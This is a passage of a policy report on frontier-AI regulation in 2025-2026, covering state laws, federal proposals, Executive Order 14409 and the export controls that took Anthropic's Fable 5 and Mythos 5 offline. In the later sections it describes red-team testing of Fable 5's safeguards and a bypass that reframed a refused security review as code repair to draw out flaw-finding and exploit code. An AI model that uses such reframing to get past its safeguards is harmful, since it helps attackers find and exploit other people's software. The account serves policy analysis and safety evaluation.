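| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
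| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Rewritten before it took effect | Yes, through a court | 72 hours | $10 million, $30 million for repeat violations |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | 72 hours | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |

A fine of $1 million is unlikely to stop a developer from releasing a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The penalties in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act make more sense as a way to make companies disclose information. Officials can use that information in other ways, and if people are later harmed, a court can compare the company's conduct with its published framework.

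Illinois's SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported in May 2026, included the outside audit that California had dropped. The auditor would check whether a company was following its own safety framework but would not test the model. As the newsletter points out, a company could write a framework that ignored a known risk and still pass.

Even these lighter laws have met opposition in Washington. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025) explains that the same order told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress had twice refused to override the states, according to *Becoming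 Ungovernable*.

### Federal proposals and the AI Diffusion Rule

The federal government came closest to a standing control on frontier models in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued mainly to control exports of AI chips, also added model weights to the export control list for the first time. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, and BIS would normally have refused. Under an exception, companies based in the United States and 18 close allies could move weights among most countries if they met security conditions.

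The rule would have done little to stop a public release. It did not apply to open-weight models, and its control on weights covered copies of the file, not ordinary hosted access. It was meant to keep the files away from rival states and thieves. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would extend export controls to some technology used over the internet.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule in the meantime, so the control on weights never had any practical effect. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and offended the countries it placed in a second tier.

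Proposals for a federal licence predate the rule. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government consider licensing the most capable models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for a licensing body that September. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would send models trained with more than 10^26 operations to a testing programme at the Energy Department. A developer that released a model without complying with the programme would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill requires developers to take part in testing but does not clearly require their models to pass.

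In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. In July, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, members of Congress proposed that developers be able to suspend or shut down their models when risks are severe (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). By early December, Congress had passed no law requiring approval before release, and Executive Order 14409 offered only voluntary review.

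### How often European rules have delayed a model

Opponents of new powers often argue that regulation keeps good models away from the public. The best evidence on this is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the AI governance research institute GovAI. GovAI collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared when each model reached the United States, the EU and the UK, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any gap.

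Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model available. The main exception was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which was the top-ranked model at the time. Its web version reached the EU 71 days late, but European software developers could use the model through the API from the first day.

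GovAI attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Another nine were mainly due to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for European languages. The regulation was usually data protection law, especially where companies had trained on personal data. Features that handled images, audio or live video had more problems than text features. The EU and UK have similar data protection laws, so GovAI suggests that the gap between them comes from tougher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance there on how the law applies to AI.

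The study's 11% covers every release that was late or missing in Europe, whatever the cause, including those where a company chose to wait. Euronews (2026) overstated this finding when it reported that data protection rules had left 11% of releases "delayed or blocked". It attributed all of them to those rules, and "blocked" suggests that a regulator stepped in. Regulators do sometimes step in. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The order in effect took a leading AI service offline there more than three years before the Commission acquired its powers under the AI Act.

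GovAI judged the causes itself and calls those judgements tentative. Companies don't always explain a delay, and a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act itself had delayed anything. However, the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study and nobody could yet enforce them, so the study can't show how the Commission's new powers will affect releases. The study shows that companies will hold back a model over legal uncertainty alone, and that they did so less as regulators explained the rules. GovAI found no publicly released model that companies had delayed or withheld in either market in the first five months of 2026. It concluded that US national security concerns might now be the greater barrier to European access.

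### The argument over a power to block

Anthropic is the most prominent developer to ask that the government have this power. On 10 June 2026, the day after it launched Fable 5, it proposed a testing system based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft before they may carry passengers. Under the proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed the tests.

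The main argument for a statutory power is that companies under commercial pressure do not reliably keep voluntary promises. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* cites researchers who checked how well 16 companies had kept the safety commitments they made to the White House from 2023. The average score was 52%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on securing their model weights. A sceptic could answer that this supports mandatory duties and fines, but that a veto over releases needs a further argument. To defend its position, Anthropic has to argue that some harms are too large or too hard to reverse for a later fine to help. That argument is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them.

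OpenAI has moved to a position in between. Its June 2026 blueprint would require the most capable developers to submit their models to CAISI for testing before release, but CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of the blueprint, observes that CAISI's staffing would limit how much such a requirement could constrain developers. The deadline does have a legal advantage. The Ninth Circuit panel faulted the encryption rules partly because an application could wait on the president indefinitely, and a licensing law without a time limit would invite the same challenge wherever the First Amendment protects the release.

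Khan's more damaging objection is that there is no agreed way to measure some of the risks. Evaluators have no accepted test for loss of control, or for how much an AI system speeds up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's blueprint doesn't define "severe risk". An official who can block a model on such vague grounds has the kind of discretion that troubled the judges in *Bernstein*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise finds that countries and US states still disagree on key definitions and on which models the rules should cover. Supporters can reply that a law could start with the risks testers understand best and add others later, but the hardest decisions, about the least understood risks, would still depend on somebody's judgement.

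Newsom argued in his veto message that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. This is a good objection to a fixed threshold. The AI Act partly answers it by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities warrant it, but this makes smaller developers less certain whether the rules will apply to them.

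Another concern is competition. A company crossing the threshold for the first time would have to pay for audits and wait for tests, which its larger rivals could handle easily. Khan compares these requirements to a tollbooth. OpenAI argues that a law limited to the gravest risks would spare startups. Khan replies that nobody can tell until Congress decides where to set the threshold and who pays.

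In its legislative framework of March 2026, the White House asked Congress not to create a federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely instead on existing agencies with expertise in their own fields (White House, 2026). It also wanted to bar the states from regulating AI development. The administration said it wanted to promote American dominance in AI and avoid the burden of fifty different sets of rules.

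The best reply to the White House is its own conduct three months later, when an existing agency used powers designed for exports to stop a frontier model. Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no hearing first. Rejecting a licensing law had not kept the government from blocking releases, and an AI statute could at least have specified what the government had to find and how the company could contest it. The counter-argument is that officials would use a purpose-built power far more often than an awkward one, and might keep the old power as well. Congress could meet the second concern by making the new procedure the only lawful way to stop a release, but Executive Order 14409 took the opposite approach and left every agency's existing powers intact.

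## Voluntary review before release in the United States, February to June 2026

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress not to create an AI regulator. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use the company's models. Less than three months later, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before releasing them. Anthropic's decision in April to keep a new model off the open market best explains the change. The military dispute matters too, because it showed other developers what could happen to a company that refused a government request, even though it was legally free to do so.

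### The supply-chain designation

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance. Both bans were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the bans.

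On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In social media posts the next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

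Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that Hegseth had made two designations under separate statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. He must first find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and has broader wording. Both statutes concern what the government buys, so neither designation stopped Anthropic from releasing a model to anyone else.

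Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation and the wider bans on 26 March while the case continued. The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to pause the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that they still thought Anthropic was likely to suffer some irreparable harm and promised to move quickly.

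Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond first, and had misused § 3252, which does not let the secretary ban a company from other agencies or order contractors to boycott it. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael described Anthropic as hostile and cited its dealings with the press. Two days after the date on the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating, writing "I think we are very close here". Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

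Michael soon announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right, because the second designation remained in force. The D.C. Circuit upheld it two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 act turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority reasoned that because Anthropic admits it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would make Claude refuse others the military needed.

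The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since she had applied a different statute. That explains why the courts differed on the statutory question, but not on the constitutional one. Lin found that Hegseth had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, whereas the D.C. Circuit found that he had acted because the contract talks failed. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out this inconsistency in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) and warns that the ruling could apply much more broadly. If the mere ability to manipulate a product makes its supplier a risk, the government might also call a cloud company a risk for threatening to cut off service over unpaid bills.

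On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had applied a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court rehears the case and rules differently, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, while the rest of the government can still use Anthropic's products.

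### Mythos Preview

On 7 April, the day before the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public. The company had concluded that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers do not know about and so have not fixed. Anyone with access to the model could have used it to look for ways into the affected systems.

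Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders find and patch flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to it. By early June the company had invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

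No law required any of this. Anthropic restricted the model on its own judgement and chose the partners itself, so a private company decided who got the first chance to repair software that governments and banks depend on. Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting outsiders use the model, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos. According to news reports from around that time, which Lin cited, the White House budget office was preparing for agencies to use the model, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were already deploying it.

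The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one arm of the department was using an Anthropic model while the department's leaders maintained that the company's products endangered its systems. Lin treated this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. The NSA's use of the model also suggests how much officials wanted its abilities, and why they might worry about who else would get them.

Anthropic's account supports the link between Mythos and the change in policy. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June, Anthropic said that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach in Trump's June order. That work would have begun around 21 April, days after the White House meeting. Anthropic had a reason to stress its cooperation by the end of June, and the order does not mention Mythos. But most of the order concerns defending computer systems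 against advanced AI, the problem that Mythos had made urgent.

### The CAISI agreements

In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such arrangements, and Anthropic had been testing models with the government for nearly two years. CAISI could now examine unreleased models from five leading American developers, but the agreements gave it no veto, and each company still decided whether to launch.

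The June order gave the NSA the main decision, whether a model needed special handling, and did not mention CAISI by name. In its part on new models, the order includes the Commerce Department only as a department to consult, through the standards institute that houses CAISI. *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter issue, relayed reports that some officials had pushed to place AI security under the traditional national security agencies. A developer could therefore cooperate fully with CAISI and still not have dealt with the NSA.

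### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Its opening section repeats the administration's refusal to burden AI companies with heavy regulation, then adds that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". The administration reconciled the order with its earlier position by presenting early access to models as a security partnership rather than as regulation.

Section 2 concerns the defences of the government and of vulnerable organisations. Officials had 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian networks, and the Treasury had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where companies could volunteer to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The cybersecurity agency CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

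Section 3 deals with the models themselves and gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to carry it out. Under Section 3(a), they had to develop the classified benchmark, and the NSA's director would set the threshold for a covered frontier model after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The threshold does not cover other dangers, so a model could be exceptionally good at designing biological viruses and still not be covered. The order also does not use a computing figure like the one in the EU's AI Act, which a developer can work out for itself.

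Section 3(b) calls for officials to design the voluntary framework with developers. The access period would last up to 30 days, whereas a draft in May had allowed 90. A developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered, and could choose the trusted partners together with the government. Rules would protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property.

In the order's text, published in the Federal Register, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter mistakenly described them as a period before general release. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could give the government one week, give its partners another, and then launch to the public without departing from the order.

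The arrangement closely resembles Project Glasswing, except that the government gets access first and has a say in who gets it next. The resemblance is unsurprising if Anthropic helped officials develop the arrangement. It shifts some influence from the developer to the state, because a company that wants to release a model early to banks or utilities under the framework has to discuss the list of recipients with officials.

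The most important clause for a developer that wants to refuse review is Section 3(c), which says that nothing in Section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing, publishing or releasing a model. Section 5(a) leaves agencies' other powers in place, and Section 5(c) says the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government. If officials began demanding permission for releases, a developer could cite Section 3(c), but to win a lawsuit it would have to rely on a statute or the Constitution, as Anthropic did in the supply-chain cases.

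Section 4 tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers or to commit other crimes while doing so. It does not require developers to submit their models for review.

### Whether a developer could say no

Under the order, a developer could lawfully decline to ask whether its model was covered, refuse the government access to it, choose its own partners and release the model whenever it liked. The order contains no penalty for any of this. The developer would still have to obey other laws, such as California's requirement to publish a report on a new frontier model. In early June the voluntary framework did not yet exist, because officials had until August to write it.

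Some people nevertheless argue that the scheme was mandatory in practice. After the government forced Fable 5 offline, Transformer argued that companies could no longer treat a request as optional. The earlier Pentagon dispute gives this view some support. Anthropic was legally free to reject the Pentagon's contract terms, but when it did, Trump cut it off from every federal agency and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the phase-out. The Pentagon reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic on 3 June, one day after Trump signed the order (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). Any developer with large federal contracts would have noticed that the NSA director, who would decide which models were covered, worked in the department that had blacklisted Anthropic.

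Supporters of the scheme can point to the plain words of Section 3(c). They can also point out that Hegseth's designations in the Pentagon dispute lost Anthropic customers but never stopped it from releasing a model. Lin suspended the broadest measures within a month, and officials were discussing Mythos with the company three weeks after that. Developers also had their own reasons to take part, since government testers might find weaknesses they had missed, and an early release to defenders would reduce the damage from a later public one.

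For the week between the order and the launch of Fable 5, the defenders have the stronger case that the scheme was voluntary. Nobody had yet set a threshold, and a developer risked little by waiting for the details. The pressure also depended on how much business a company did with the government, because the threat of a blacklist means far less to a firm with no federal customers. The argument for calling the scheme mandatory became much stronger on 12 June, when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 under a power that Section 5(a) had left untouched.

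### What testers had done by 9 June

Anthropic said in April that it hoped to offer models as capable as Mythos to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. It launched Fable 5 two months later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. Anthropic said the safeguards had improved. In the month before launch, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on them.

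Fable's new classifiers screened for requests about hacking, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. When they flagged one, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In tests where nobody tried to evade them, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks.

The harder test was whether people could get past the classifiers on purpose. In its launch announcement of 9 June, Anthropic reported the results of several efforts:

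- Participants in an outside bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding flaws, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.
- One outside partner sent single requests for help with cyberattacks, some of them using any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable complied with none.
- Anthropic ran an automated attacker that could try for 400 turns, starting again whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable resisted better than the company's earlier public models, though the tasks were mostly simple ones.
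- Other outside testers had found no universal jailbreak for long hacking tasks. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

The British result is the most informative of these. The institute made partial progress with little time, and the finding is more credible because it is the only unfavourable one among figures that all come from the company selling the model. Anthropic aimed to make universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough for it to catch attackers before they succeeded, and it began keeping all traffic on the new models for 30 days to help with this. It did not claim that Fable was impossible to jailbreak.

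The US government's role is harder to establish. The launch announcement named the British institute but no US agency as a tester of Fable's safeguards. Three days later, in its statement on the order, Anthropic said that the US government, the British institute, private organisations and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for "thousands of hours in total" in the weeks before launch. That total covers all four groups, so it doesn't show how much testing the US government did. CAISI is the most likely US tester, given its arrangement with the company. At the end of June, Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and improved safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong, but it did not say whether they had tested the originals before 9 June.

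The US government had no standard for Fable 5 to pass, so even extensive American testing would not have amounted to approval. Anthropic judged the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version, good enough and released it. Mythos 5 went only to existing Glasswing partners, and Anthropic planned to add others in consultation with the government.

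## The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

US officials apparently did not ask Anthropic to hold back Fable 5 before its launch on Tuesday 9 June. On Friday 12 June, after Amazon reported a way to bypass the model's safeguards, they asked Anthropic to withdraw it. Anthropic refused until the binding order arrived a few hours later. Though brief, the refusal is the clearest case of an American developer keeping a frontier model on the market against the government's wishes.

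### Whether officials objected before the launch

Some officials wanted to restrict Anthropic before Fable 5 came out, but over Mythos, which it had limited to chosen partners since April. In the weeks before the launch, the company gave the government a list of 111 organisations that were to get access, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Other news accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

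The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over this, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the telecommunications firm without such a threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 appeared, so officials were already considering them when Amazon called.

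None of this was a request to hold back Fable 5. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the launch. People close to the matter also said that Commerce Department agencies had tested the model and approved it days earlier, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Any such approval must have been informal.

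An administration official nevertheless accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the June executive order. Multiple sources said the government had told the company that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. But the order's voluntary framework did not exist yet, so Anthropic had no procedure to follow.

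One early report could suggest that the administration asked Anthropic for a pause before the launch. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause releasing the models. A fuller Axios account the next day dated those efforts to Friday, three days after the launch. David Sacks, the White House adviser who publicly made the government's case, also began his account with the jailbreak. He would have had good reason to mention an earlier refusal if there had been one.

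### Amazon's report and the refused request

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company. Its researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards in launch week, found a way past them, and told Anthropic first. It is unclear why they were testing the safeguards, but Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

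On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding with White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day, but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models, as Herrera and Nolan reported. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

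The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An official said the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source close to the company told FOX Business that the first call came at 1 p.m. and included the 90-minute deadline. The official also told FOX Business that the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. Anthropic's side denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

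Amodei spoke to senior officials that day and argued that the bypass was narrow. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision, according to the Politico report that Nolan cites. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, drew on the same reporting to say that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were also on the calls, and that the officials considered Amazon's findings sufficient proof.

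Sacks says Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic said the company never refused to resolve the problem.

It is fairly certain that Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5, since the model stayed online well past the deadline and Anthropic's side says the government asked for its removal. It is much less clear whether the company also refused to attempt a fix. Security experts told the Financial Times that fixing this kind of problem would take weeks of research. Anthropic could have offered to start that work with the model still online and believed it was cooperating, while officials who wanted the danger gone by mid-afternoon took the offer as a refusal.

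Anthropic was free to refuse, but a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no export controls if the company had paused access or moved to fix the flaw. If that is true, Anthropic misjudged the risk of refusing, since a pause of a few days would have harmed it far less than the 18-day order did.

### What the letter required

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the 90 minutes had run out. It was an "is informed" letter. BIS usually controls goods and software through published lists, but these letters go to single companies and are confidential, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The public saw the text only because Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June.

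Lutnick cited two provisions:

- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a BIS regulation, allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in "military-intelligence" use. It concerns a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

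He did not explain which military-intelligence use he feared or why a rule about certain countries justified a worldwide restriction. Whether these provisions could support the order is a separate legal question.

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists four kinds of transaction that required a licence. Anthropic needed one to send either model out of the United States, to send it from one foreign country to another, to transfer it within a foreign country, or to release it to a "foreign person" inside the United States.

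Under these rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the order limited the models to US citizens. That slightly overstates the restriction, because green card holders could keep their access, though an Anthropic engineer on a work visa could not. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on the models' weights could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

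To get a licence, Anthropic had to apply through SNAP-R, BIS's online portal, and mention the letter in the application. Lutnick required an "individually-validated license", the kind an exporter applies for before a particular export. Applying this way is practical for a chipmaker with a few dozen large foreign buyers, but Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and a separate application for each of them would have been impractical.

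Lutnick warned of criminal as well as civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on the letter. The first news accounts had mentioned only financial and civil penalties.

The requirement had no end date and would last until BIS revised or withdrew it in another letter. Lutnick did not say what Anthropic had to do for that to happen. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, but an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could work on a fix but had little control over how fast the government secured those systems.

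### Why Americans lost access too

The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving citizens and permanent residents, but the company could not check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Business accounts were harder still, because an American bank is not a foreign person but some of the employees using its account may be. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed internal controls for checking users' nationality.

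Anthropic chose to remove the models completely, as Albergotti wrote, but Lutnick seems to have expected it. According to a Wall Street Journal reporter's post collected on Backlist, Amodei told him after learning of the ban on foreign use, "This means we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point". If the exchange is accurate, it supports Transformer's earlier argument that the government wanted Fable 5 gone for everyone and used export controls to achieve this. It would also explain why the order barred only foreigners, which would have been a poor remedy for the danger officials described, since an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one.

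Narrower compliance was less realistic for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. To restore Fable 5 to verified Americans, Anthropic would have had to collect passports or green cards from a huge number of users, and it would have risked penalties for each mistake. It could perhaps have built such a system over weeks, but not in an evening. It would also have had to keep its own foreign staff away from the models while running the service.

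Mythos 5 had only a few vetted partners, so Anthropic could plausibly have worked out with the American ones, within days, which of their staff could use it. But those partners also employ foreigners. The Commerce Department dealt with this on 26 June by dropping the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of named organisations and their foreign staff, as described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Access by list was therefore workable, but it needed the government's consent, and on the night of 12 June a full shutdown was the only response that clearly complied.

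### How serious the jailbreak was

The government made alarming public claims but gave little detail. In a passage quoted by Rozenshtein, Sacks wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also wrote that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. FOX Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities, which would come close to a universal jailbreak. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached only "portions" of those abilities, and the government has published no evidence for the stronger claim.

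Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a report that it believed led to the order. In its view, the technique revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the research at Anthropic's request. She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty. Anthropic picked her, which is a reason for some caution, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Administration sources dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether she described the research correctly.

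In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris wrote that the researchers gave the model open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it helped when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris did not consider this a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day.

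But attackers can use the same help. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) explains that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so someone could submit another organisation's code and learn its weaknesses from the repairs. Mythos was frightening because it could do much more, finding several flaws and chaining them into a complete attack on its own.

Moussouris also wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. She was partly right, because although Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique, it also hindered ordinary coding work.

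Anthropic published further test results on 30 June. It disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from its first statement and one that makes the government's alarm easier to understand. It then tested whether weaker models could match what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report:

| What Fable 5 did | Weaker models that did the same |
|---|---|
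| Identified the software flaws | Many, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |
| Wrote code exploiting one flaw | Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the results fit what Moussouris had described two weeks earlier. Kimi K2.7 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so even foreign attackers could still get this particular help after Fable 5 was shut down.

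The results don't show whether the technique could get Fable 5 to reveal an undiscovered flaw that only a model as strong as Mythos could find. Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted, so it is not surprising that weaker models could find them too. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but neither side has published a test using an undiscovered flaw of that kind.

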